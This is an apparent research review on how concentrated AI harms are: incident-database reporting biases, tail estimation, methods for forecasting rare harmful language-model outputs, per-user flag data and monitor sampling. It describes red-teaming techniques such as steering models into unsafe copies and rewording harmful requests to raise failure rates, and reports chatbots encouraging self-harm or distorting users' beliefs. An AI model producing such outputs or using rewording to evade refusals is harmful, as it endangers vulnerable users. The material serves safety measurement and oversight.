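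Insurers can limit their losses by capping what each policy pays and by excluding failures of the underlying model. The paper considers coverage in the billions of dollars for large companies achievable by 2030, but expects ordinary private insurers to offer almost none for catastrophes above $50 billion. A cap doesn't reduce the harm, so losses above it fall on the company that used the AI system or, if that company cannot pay, on the people harmed.

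## How does reporting distort the picture, and what should a database record?

An AI incident enters a public database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and reports it, and the database then includes the report. Dramatic incidents are more likely than mild ones to be included, so recorded harm can look more concentrated than actual harm. The rules for counting incidents can distort the picture even more, because they can create a heavy tail in the data or hide one.

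### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One example it gives is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes.

**Detection.** Someone has to notice a harm before it can be reported. A rejected applicant sees one refusal, and finding a pattern requires comparing many decisions. Slow harms and harms spread thinly over many people often go unnoticed.

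**Attribution.** Someone has to recognise that AI contributed to the harm. A person who applies to a bank, for example, may assume that an employee made the decision. This filter removes harm from AI systems that people don't see, and harm with several possible causes. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is sometimes impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

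A harm can be reported only if a record of it exists and survives. A bank, for example, may never have logged its model's inputs, or may delete the logs when it replaces the model. Evidence of harm in private conversations is easily lost in the same ways.

An incident is reported only if someone who has the record discloses it. The bank has little reason to do so, and the applicant may not be able to afford a lawsuit. Governments may also keep terrorism-related incidents secret for national security.

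A database is less likely to pick up a report that appears only in a local newspaper in another language. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they happen to read. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The reading habits of a few people therefore influence which incidents the database contains.

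To be recorded, a report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A gradual harm may not qualify if the definition requires a sudden event, and a near miss may qualify in one database but not another.

Small differences at each filter compound because the chances multiply. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each filter has a 53% chance of passing all six. A harm with a 50% chance at each has a 1.6% chance of passing all six, so it is about 34 times less likely to appear in the database.

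Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, a chatbot encouraged an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For that year, the AI Incident Database had two matching incidents, both individual suicides. The estimate is probably too high, because they applied OpenAI's failure rates for especially challenging conversations to all conversations on the subject. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the database contained only about one case in 12,000, and those two were among the most severe.

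### News reports and official collision reports

Self-driving cars provide the best available test of news-based records. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report any collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these collisions with monthly counts of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. They report covering 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months.

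The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Delays in news coverage do not explain the mismatch. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction produced correlations no higher than 0.199, none of them statistically significant.

They also assigned every month in each series to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.062.

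Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The news-based series had no incidents in 54% of months, but companies reported at least one collision every month, so the phases could match in at most 46% of months. The two sources also cover different events. The database includes incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance software and incidents outside California, while the official reports cover only companies testing in the state.

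Even so, the news-based series would have been a poor guide to what was happening on California's roads. A method for finding sudden shifts detected five in the official series and three in the news-based one, and only two coincided.

### What companies tell investors

Companies often know more about their incidents than journalists do, but they rarely describe them to investors. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 of 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched the companies' main securities filings from the 12 months after each incident.

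Only 4 of the 307 incidents appeared in the filings as identifiable events. For 3 others, the filings mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation. For 278, they contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm. To check the search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in full and found nothing the search had missed.

These figures do not show that companies broke any rules. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and few incidents are large enough to matter to investors in Alphabet or Meta, which together account for 167 of the 307 incidents. The incidents companies did disclose tended to have legal consequences or large financial effects, such as about $304 million for the property company Zillow and $478 million for Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business.

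In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with more data. They merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to filings from before and after each incident. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

Linking incidents to companies also changes which harms remain in the data. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those linked to a company, largely because 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents had no identifiable provider or deployer. A ranking of companies by recorded harm would therefore leave out much of the harm from scams and deepfakes.

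Chincholikar and Chawla found no clear sign that companies disclose severe incidents more often than less severe ones. Their filings covered 2 of 42 severe incidents, 1 of 50 moderate ones and 4 of 215 limited ones, counting legal consequences. With so few disclosures, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a threefold difference in disclosure rates between severe and limited incidents.

### How selective reporting changes the tail

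If severe incidents are more likely to reach a database than mild ones, the recorded tail will look heavier than the real one. Suppose severities follow a power law with tail index α, and the probability of an incident being reported is proportional to s^b, where s is its severity. If b is 0.5, an incident four times as severe is twice as likely to appear in the records.

The density of incidents at severity s is proportional to s^(−α−1). Multiplying it by the chance of reporting gives the density of recorded incidents:

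s^(−α−1) × s^b = s^(−(α−b)−1)

This is also a power law, but with a tail index of α − b.

With α = 2 and b = 0.5, the recorded tail index is 1.5. The top 1% of incidents then appear to account for about 22% of the harm, when the true share is 10%. If the smallest incident harms one person, the average number of people harmed per incident appears to be three instead of two. The records would still form a straight line on logarithmic axes, so an analyst looking at the plot would have no reason to suspect a problem.

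The distortion stops at some incident size because the chance of reporting cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the database includes 1% of incidents that harm one person, and b is 0.5. An incident that harms 10,000 people is then 100 times as likely to be included, so the database includes every incident of that size or larger. Above that size, the recorded tail has its true index of 2, and the line on the plot becomes steeper.

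An analyst may never have enough data to see this bend, because in the example only one incident in 100 million harms more than 10,000 people. If b were 1, reporting would be complete above 100 people, and about one recorded incident in 200 would harm more than that. A database with 10,000 records would contain about 50 such incidents, enough to estimate α with a standard error of about 0.3.

Selective reporting can exaggerate a heavy tail, but it cannot create one from light-tailed severities. It only removes incidents, so the records cannot contain more incidents above a given size than occurred. If severities are exponential, the recorded tail must eventually fall at least as fast as an exponential.

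Some large harms, though, consist of many small losses that hardly anyone reports. If most large harms are like this, b could be negative, and the recorded tail would look too light.

### One incident or a thousand?

Merging victims into one record can create a heavy tail, as in the example based on the Dutch benefits scandal. The counting rule also changes k. Suppose 100 systems harm one person each, another harms 1,000 people, and every victim is harmed equally badly. An editor could record one incident for each system or one for each victim.

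| | One incident per system | One incident per victim |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 101 | 1,100 |
| People harmed in the largest incident | 1,000 | 1 |
| Largest incident's share of all harm | 91% | 0.1% |
| Most incidents from one system | 1 | 1,000 |
| Dispersion parameter k across systems | None, since the counts are all equal | About 0.01 |
| Worst system's share of all harm | 91% | 91% |

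The worst system's share of harm is the same whether a database records one incident per system or one per victim, so it is safer to compare between databases than α or k. Recording one incident per system makes the severities look extremely concentrated and gives every system the same count, while recording one per victim makes the severities equal and the counts extremely overdispersed.

Real databases mix the two approaches. Human editors at the AI Incident Database decide which incident a new report belongs to. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports per incident. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, but a single entry covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Paeth and colleagues explain that news reports often lack the details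 needed to separate such crashes.

The database also records repeated failures as "variants", which have the same causes as a known incident, produce similar harm and involve the same AI system. This saves editors from writing thousands of nearly identical entries about chatbot errors. But an analyst who counts only incidents will miss the clusters that k measures.

The OECD's monitor is more likely to count one event several times. It groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article about the same event published a month later may become a new incident. A tragedy that stays in the news could therefore look like a cluster of separate incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

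Articles about general patterns can also distort severity. For the same question, the AI Incident Database had 12 matches in 2025, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. In a tail analysis, they would look like two enormous incidents, although neither describes a single event.

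Software could make some of these decisions more consistent. Russo and colleagues built a tool that ranks existing incidents by how similar in meaning they are to a new report. It performed considerably better with full descriptions than with titles alone. It could help editors find duplicates, but they would still have to decide what counts as one incident.

### Estimating what is missing

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can sometimes show how many are missing from both. This method, called capture-recapture, was first used to count wild animals, and epidemiologists use it to correct disease registers.

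Suppose one database contains 300 incidents, another contains 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 30% of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 300/0.3, or 1,000. The two databases together contain 440 different incidents, so 560 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that appearing in one database does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. This is doubtful for AI incidents, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many news sources, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If 4,000 further incidents never reached the news, neither database could include them, and the estimate would still be 1,000. A better approach would pair a news-based database with a source that collects incidents in another way, such as insurance claims or court records.

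An analyst could also measure b by comparing a database with a complete official list. If a news-based database contained 2% of the incidents that harmed one person and 20% of those that harmed 100, the chance of reporting would rise tenfold while severity rose a hundredfold, so b would be 0.5. The analyst could then add 0.5 to the recorded tail index.

When no second source exists, an analyst can at least calculate how wrong a figure might be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 60% of recorded incidents involve fraud and half of all incidents are missing. The true share is between 30%, if none of the missing incidents involve fraud, and 80%, if all of them do. If 90% are missing, the range is 6% to 96%. The records can give only a minimum for total harm, because one missing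 incident could be larger than all the others combined.

Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden difference between systems would have to be to explain an apparent risk. Suppose highly automated systems cause harm three times as often as others, perhaps because companies use them for riskier work. To account for the whole difference, riskier work would need a risk ratio of at least 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4, with both automation and harm. The E-value does not correct for missing incidents.

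Recent incident counts need to be corrected for reporting delay. In Abraham and colleagues' data, reports on autonomous vehicles arrived an average of 170 days after the incident. If 40% of incidents usually reach a database within a month, and it has recorded 8 so far for last month, the final total will probably be about 20. This correction is only possible if the database stores both the date of each incident and the date its report arrived. Allmendinger and colleagues found a date when the harm began for only 4,276 of their 9,001 incidents.

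Accounting for exposure can reverse an apparent trend. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. These percentages rely on the same OpenAI failure rates as before, so the decline is more credible than the exact percentages.

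For self-driving cars, the evidence of improvement is weaker. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of news-reported incidents was almost flat while the rate per million miles driven in California fell, but the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

Exposure is hardest to measure for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

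### What a database should record

Most of these corrections need information that public databases lack or store only in free text. Five fields would most improve an analysis of concentration.

| Field | What to enter | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Number harmed | Lowest, best and highest estimates, separate from the number exposed | Estimating top shares and α |
| Source identifier | Company, product, model and version | Counting incidents per system and estimating k |
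| Links between events | Whether two entries describe the same event, share a cause, or one led to the other | Recounting under a different rule and separating contagion from common causes |
| Exposure | Users, conversations or miles, with the period they cover | Calculating rates |
| Date of detection | When someone first noticed the harm, alongside the dates when it began and entered the database | Correcting for delay |

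A database should define who counts as harmed, as well as record a range for the number. In 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. Russo and colleagues quote two figures, 24 workers who went to hospital (from the AI Incident Database's description) and 54 who needed treatment (from a news report). Both may be right, but they measure different degrees of harm.

Srivastava and Sah also propose recording how automated the system was at the time and having companies log failures that people caught before any harm occurred. These near misses would help show whether a safeguard reduced the number of failures or only stopped them from causing harm.

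Some facts will remain unknown even if the law requires companies to report, because nobody logged them or the logs no longer exist. A database should therefore distinguish "unknown" from zero. Otherwise an incident with an unknown number of victims could end up among the mildest in the data, even if it was one of the worst.

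## Do model failures come from a few inputs and a few users?

A developer can look for failures without waiting for incident reports, by testing a model on thousands of inputs or searching records of real conversations. Tests suggest that a small fraction of inputs can cause most of a model's rare failures. There is much less evidence about users, because AI companies publish little about how misuse and distress vary between accounts.

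### One input, many possible outputs

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability is the chance that a fixed input makes a model produce a specified behaviour. If this probability is 1 in 1,000, a tester who samples one output will almost certainly miss the behaviour, but users who send the same input 10,000 times will see it about ten times.

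Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test set and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −2.2 when p is 1 in 10,000, and 0.4 when p is a half.

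Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores often have an exponential tail. For high scores, this gives

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ c − dψ

where c and d are constants. In words, each fixed increase in the score makes such queries rarer by the same factor. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the distributions in extreme value theory. They estimate c and d by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the probability to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

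ψₙ = (ln n + c)/d

Converting this score back to an elicitation probability pₙ gives

−ln pₙ = constant × n^(−1/d)

So each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks towards zero by the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then produce a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

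If the line holds throughout the tail, this invented model fails about 1.3 times per million queries, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries account for about 91% of those failures. A test set of 1,000 queries would contain only about one of these riskiest queries.

### How good are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computing time, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of sampling many answers and judging them.

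Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, based on only 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, including those with test sets of only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

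For comparison, the researchers fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries. This fit underestimated the true risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Ordinary queries largely determine the lognormal fit, as ordinary breaches did in the study of stolen data, so it can be wrong about the few queries that matter. The Gumbel-tail method is also biased, but it usually overestimates the risk.

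In a more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries. For some substances, no query in a test set of 100 succeeded half of the time. In 75% of these cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query in a larger set would.

Failures can come from many inputs that are each unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases where the total risk was high but no single query was very likely to cause a failure.

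The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks that assumption. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test set, whereas a popular chatbot receives billions of queries.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating a very small elicitation probability by brute force takes many thousands of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. The study tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it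 had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The 74% counts every request that can fail, however rarely, so it does not show that failures are spread evenly over requests. It also depends on the automatic judge that labelled the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to fail at least once. Olmo's much lower figure suggests the judge made fewer mistakes than that, but its errors may still explain part of the increase.

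Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, which means sampling rare cases more often than they occur and reweighting them to recover the true rate. They first make an unsafe copy of the model by measuring the average difference between its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding that difference to its activity while it writes. The copy gives harmful answers much more often than the original.

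They then sample N answers from the copy and calculate

estimate = (1/N) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_copy(x)

where the sum runs over the sampled answers x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio corrects for how much more often the copy produces each answer.

For example, the copy might give a harmful answer half of the time, and each of those answers might be 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimated rate for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who took 500 samples from each would see about 250 harmful answers from the copy, but probably none from the original.

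The method becomes unreliable if the original can fail in ways that the copy rarely does. Most sets of samples will then miss those failures and give an estimate that is too low. Occasionally a set will include one, and its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues keep the copy close to the original, for instance by switching to the original after the first part of an answer.

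Their estimates generally matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to innocent questions, although the researchers used only 20 leading questions for each.

### The same request in other words

The researchers also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings.

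Whether failures come from a few inputs depends on whether inputs are counted as wordings or requests, because a small fraction of wordings may cause the failures and still involve a large fraction of requests. A developer who blocks only one dangerous wording does little to prevent failures when the same request is worded differently.

Estimates for many wordings can still help predict failures on new ones. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70%, with good results. But they appear to have split the wordings at random, which would put versions of nearly every request in both groups. If so, the test shows that the method can predict failures on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting failures on new requests.

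### Other ways to estimate rare failures

If a behaviour is extremely rare, testers may have no examples to build an unsafe copy from. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjust the model's parameters step by step to make the behaviour more common, then reweight the answers as before. They tested events as rare as one in a billion on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Among the events that were easiest to verify, estimating those rarer than one in ten million took on average over 800 times less computing than brute force, including the computing used for training.

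Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate failure rates using only the original model, without an unsafe copy. They pause the model partway through a batch of answers, duplicate unfinished answers that seem likely to end badly, and drop some of the others. They then weight the surviving answers so that the estimate remains correct on average. On three kinds of harmful request, their errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples. Those failures were not very rare, with probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as brute force.

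These methods all need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. It uses a small language model to turn random numbers into artificial prompts, and keeps the 10% that produce the longest responses. It then varies those prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest responses again, and repeats this until enough responses exceed a chosen length.

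With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoff rose from 878 tokens (pieces of words) to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final group, 33.5% of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was about 1 in 76.

These figures come from artificial prompts, and the failure they measure is wasted computing. Using a different small model to write the prompts changed some of the estimates for open-weight models by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the estimates for comparing models on the same prompts, and warn against treating the estimates as failure rates in real use.

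| Method | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model parameters, examples of the behaviour and a judge | The unsafe copy can fail in all the ways the original does |
| Yang and colleagues | Model parameters and a training signal that approximates the behaviour | The adjusted model covers the original's failures |
| Liu and colleagues | Internal activity and a scoring model | Unfinished answers give some clue to how they will end |
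| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts and responses only | The artificial prompts are a useful standard of comparison |

The best estimator also depends on which errors matter most. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A method that tended to overestimate could score best when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates. When both errors counted about equally, a less biased method often scored best.

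Developers may also want to see what a rare failure looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) studies how to find probable transcripts that show a given behaviour. A search for the worst possible prompt, by contrast, can turn up failures so contrived that no user would cause them.

### Real inputs and real harm

For a language model, the product of exposure, incident rate and mean severity can be added up over inputs:

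expected harm = Σ (times users send the input × elicitation probability × mean harm per failure)

The estimators above give only the second of these quantities. An input that fails half of the time does no harm if nobody sends it, while one that fails once in a million attempts causes about 1,000 failures if users send it a billion times.

Even models on the same website can receive very different mixes of user inputs. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, mostly from a site where people compare chatbots. Users' hostility varied 13-fold between models. Most of the variation was already present in users' first messages, so it probably reflects who chose each model and why. Two identical models could therefore have very different failure rates if they attracted different users.

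The group identified as the "worst users" probably depends on the detector too. The study compared a list of hostile phrases with OpenAI's moderation labels. Of the messages that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only about 7%.

The third quantity, harm per failure, is the hardest to estimate in a laboratory. A judge can decide whether an answer contains dangerous advice, but not whether anyone would follow it. If a model gives 10,000 rude replies and one that leads to a death, it has failed 10,001 times, but that total is almost no use for estimating how the harm is distributed.

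### How many users, and how much per user?

Prevalence is the share of users who have a problem. Concentration is how unevenly the problem is spread among those users. If 1,000 users have 10,000 flagged conversations between them, the prevalence is the same whether each user has ten or one user has 9,001 and the rest have one each.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish the number of harmful or flagged conversations per account. They mostly publish prevalence figures. The table shows prevalence estimates for ChatGPT from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

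| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. The figures describe signs of distress or attachment, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can alter the figures considerably, since even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when a condition is this rare. Of the two suicide figures, only the second includes implicit signs.

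In the table, 0.15% of users account for all the messages about emotional attachment in a week. This alone does not show extreme concentration, because any rare event looks concentrated over a short period. If every user had the same 0.15% chance each week, independently of other weeks, about 7.5% of users would show signs of attachment at least once in a year. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%. Telling these cases apart requires data that follow accounts over time.

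OpenAI's figures for emotional attachment allow the simplest estimate of the dispersion parameter k if we assume how many messages users send. If users send 50 messages a week on average, the 0.03% that are flagged come to 0.015 per user, or ten per affected user. Since 99.85% of users have none, k would be about 0.0004, far below any estimate for a disease.

That number would greatly exaggerate the clustering, because ten flagged messages may all come from one conversation. Counting flagged conversations per user would be more informative, and counting separate episodes would be better still.

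*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's largest published study of this kind, avoids the problem by counting conversations, but it cannot link them to users. The study used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. The most common severe type, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

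That is fewer than 1,500 conversations in the sample. If there were 1,400, they could have come from 1,400 people, or from 50 people with 28 conversations each. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not tell which. Complaints might not reveal the affected users either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

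### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, comes closest to providing a per-account distribution. The study followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and used automatic classifiers to check their conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence. For each classifier, the researchers ranked users by the share of their conversations that triggered that classifier.

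For most classifiers, the majority of users triggered them rarely, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth of users triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues do not report what share of flagged conversations came from the top tenth, but it could be large. As a hypothetical example, if nine-tenths of users triggered a classifier in 1% of their conversations, the top tenth did so in 30%, and everyone had the same number of conversations, the top tenth would account for 77% of the flagged conversations.

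The real share could be higher if the people with the highest rates also talk to ChatGPT more. In a 28-day trial with 981 participants, those who used ChatGPT longest tended to trigger the classifiers in a larger share of their conversations. They also reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers didn't assign how long people used ChatGPT, so heavy use may be a result of these problems as well as a cause.

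This is good evidence that emotional use is concentrated, even among heavy users. It is weaker evidence about harm, because a lonely person may benefit from talking about loneliness. The sample also leaves out ordinary users, so it cannot show what share of all emotional conversations comes from the top 1% of accounts.

Classifiers that look at one conversation at a time may also miss harm that builds up gradually, which OpenAI acknowledges is hard to recognize. A user with many mildly worrying conversations could be at greater risk than one who sends a single alarming message, yet have no flags.

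### Banned accounts

For deliberate misuse, companies mainly publish enforcement totals. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, banned users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans. Each banned account counts once, whether it broke the rules once or a thousand times. One person may also open many accounts, which makes misuse look more evenly spread than it is.

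Jengar (2026), in *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*, describes a review of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, of which 560 had used AI to prepare cyberattacks. The 67% in the headline cannot be a share of all banned accounts, because Anthropic banned hundreds of times as many in six months. The figure also describes the type of misuse, not the amount per account.

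Outside researchers can sometimes count misuse per user when conversations are public, as with Grok's replies on X. Among users who asked Grok for sexualized images of real people, a minority made a disproportionate share of the requests, but the requests were much less concentrated than SARS transmission was. The data leave out private use and users who made no such requests.

Other public collections seldom identify users. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that people chose to share from five chatbots. The chatbots' replies were more toxic in conversations where users' messages were more toxic, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. The users who send risky inputs may therefore also receive a disproportionate share of the harmful outputs. But most of the conversations have no user identifier, and people probably don't share their most incriminating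 ones.

A company could provide much better evidence without revealing what anyone wrote. It could publish how many accounts had no flagged conversations in a year, how many had one, how many had two, and so on, along with the detector's error rates. Researchers could then calculate the share of flagged conversations that came from the most-flagged accounts and estimate k directly.

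## How should a monitor sample when harm is rare and clustered?

Suppose a monitor reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot and finds no harm. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance that 3,000 independent conversations would all be harmless. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so the monitor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

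Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. By the same rule, a monitor needs about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000.

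A test that finds no harm is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much 520 harmless answers, the number of prompts in a well-known benchmark, should shift the odds between two possible harm rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by only 23%.

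### When harmful events come from the same accounts

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but harmful conversations often come from the same accounts. Suppose accounts average λ = 0.01 harmful events a month. If the events follow a Poisson distribution, an account has none with probability e^(−λ), and a monitor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one event needs

n = ln 20 / λ

accounts, or 300. If the events cluster, the negative binomial distribution gives a higher chance that an account has none. Delgado (2022), in *Detecting target species*, works out sample sizes for ecologists looking for rare animals and plants, and the same formula applies here:

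n = ln 20 / (k ln(1 + λ/k))

With k = 0.001, the monitor needs to sample 1,250 accounts. The total number of events is the same, but only about 1 account in 420 has any, and those accounts average about four events each.

Estimating the mean is harder still. Its standard error is the square root of (λ + λ²/k)/n, so a monitor who wants a standard error equal to a fraction r of the mean needs

n = (1/λ + 1/k) / r²

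For a standard error of 10% of the mean, this is 10,000 accounts without clustering and 110,000 with k = 0.001. *Survey on Endoparasites of Dairy Goats in North-Eastern Italy* used the same variance formula to decide how many goats to test on each farm, because a few animals carry most of the worms.

| Clustering, with λ = 0.01 | Accounts for a 95% chance of seeing any event | Accounts to estimate the mean to within 10% (standard error) |
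|---|---|---|
| None (Poisson) | 300 | 10,000 |
| k = 0.1 | 315 | 11,000 |
| k = 0.01 | 433 | 20,000 |
| k = 0.001 | 1,250 | 110,000 |
| k = 0.0001 | 6,492 | 1,010,000 |

Watching each account for longer hardly helps when k is small. If the same accounts stay risky, collecting ten months of data per account instead of one only reduces the 110,000 to 101,000, because the 1/k term in the formula doesn't change.

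Clustering also weakens the conclusions a monitor can draw from a sample with no harmful events. If 1,000 accounts have none, the rule of three puts the mean below 0.003 events per account at 95% confidence. If event counts follow a negative binomial distribution with dispersion k = 0.001, the limit is 0.019. With only 300 accounts, it rises to about 22 events per account, which is too high to be useful. The monitor can still conclude from those 300 accounts that fewer than 1% of accounts have any harmful events, because the accounts are independent.

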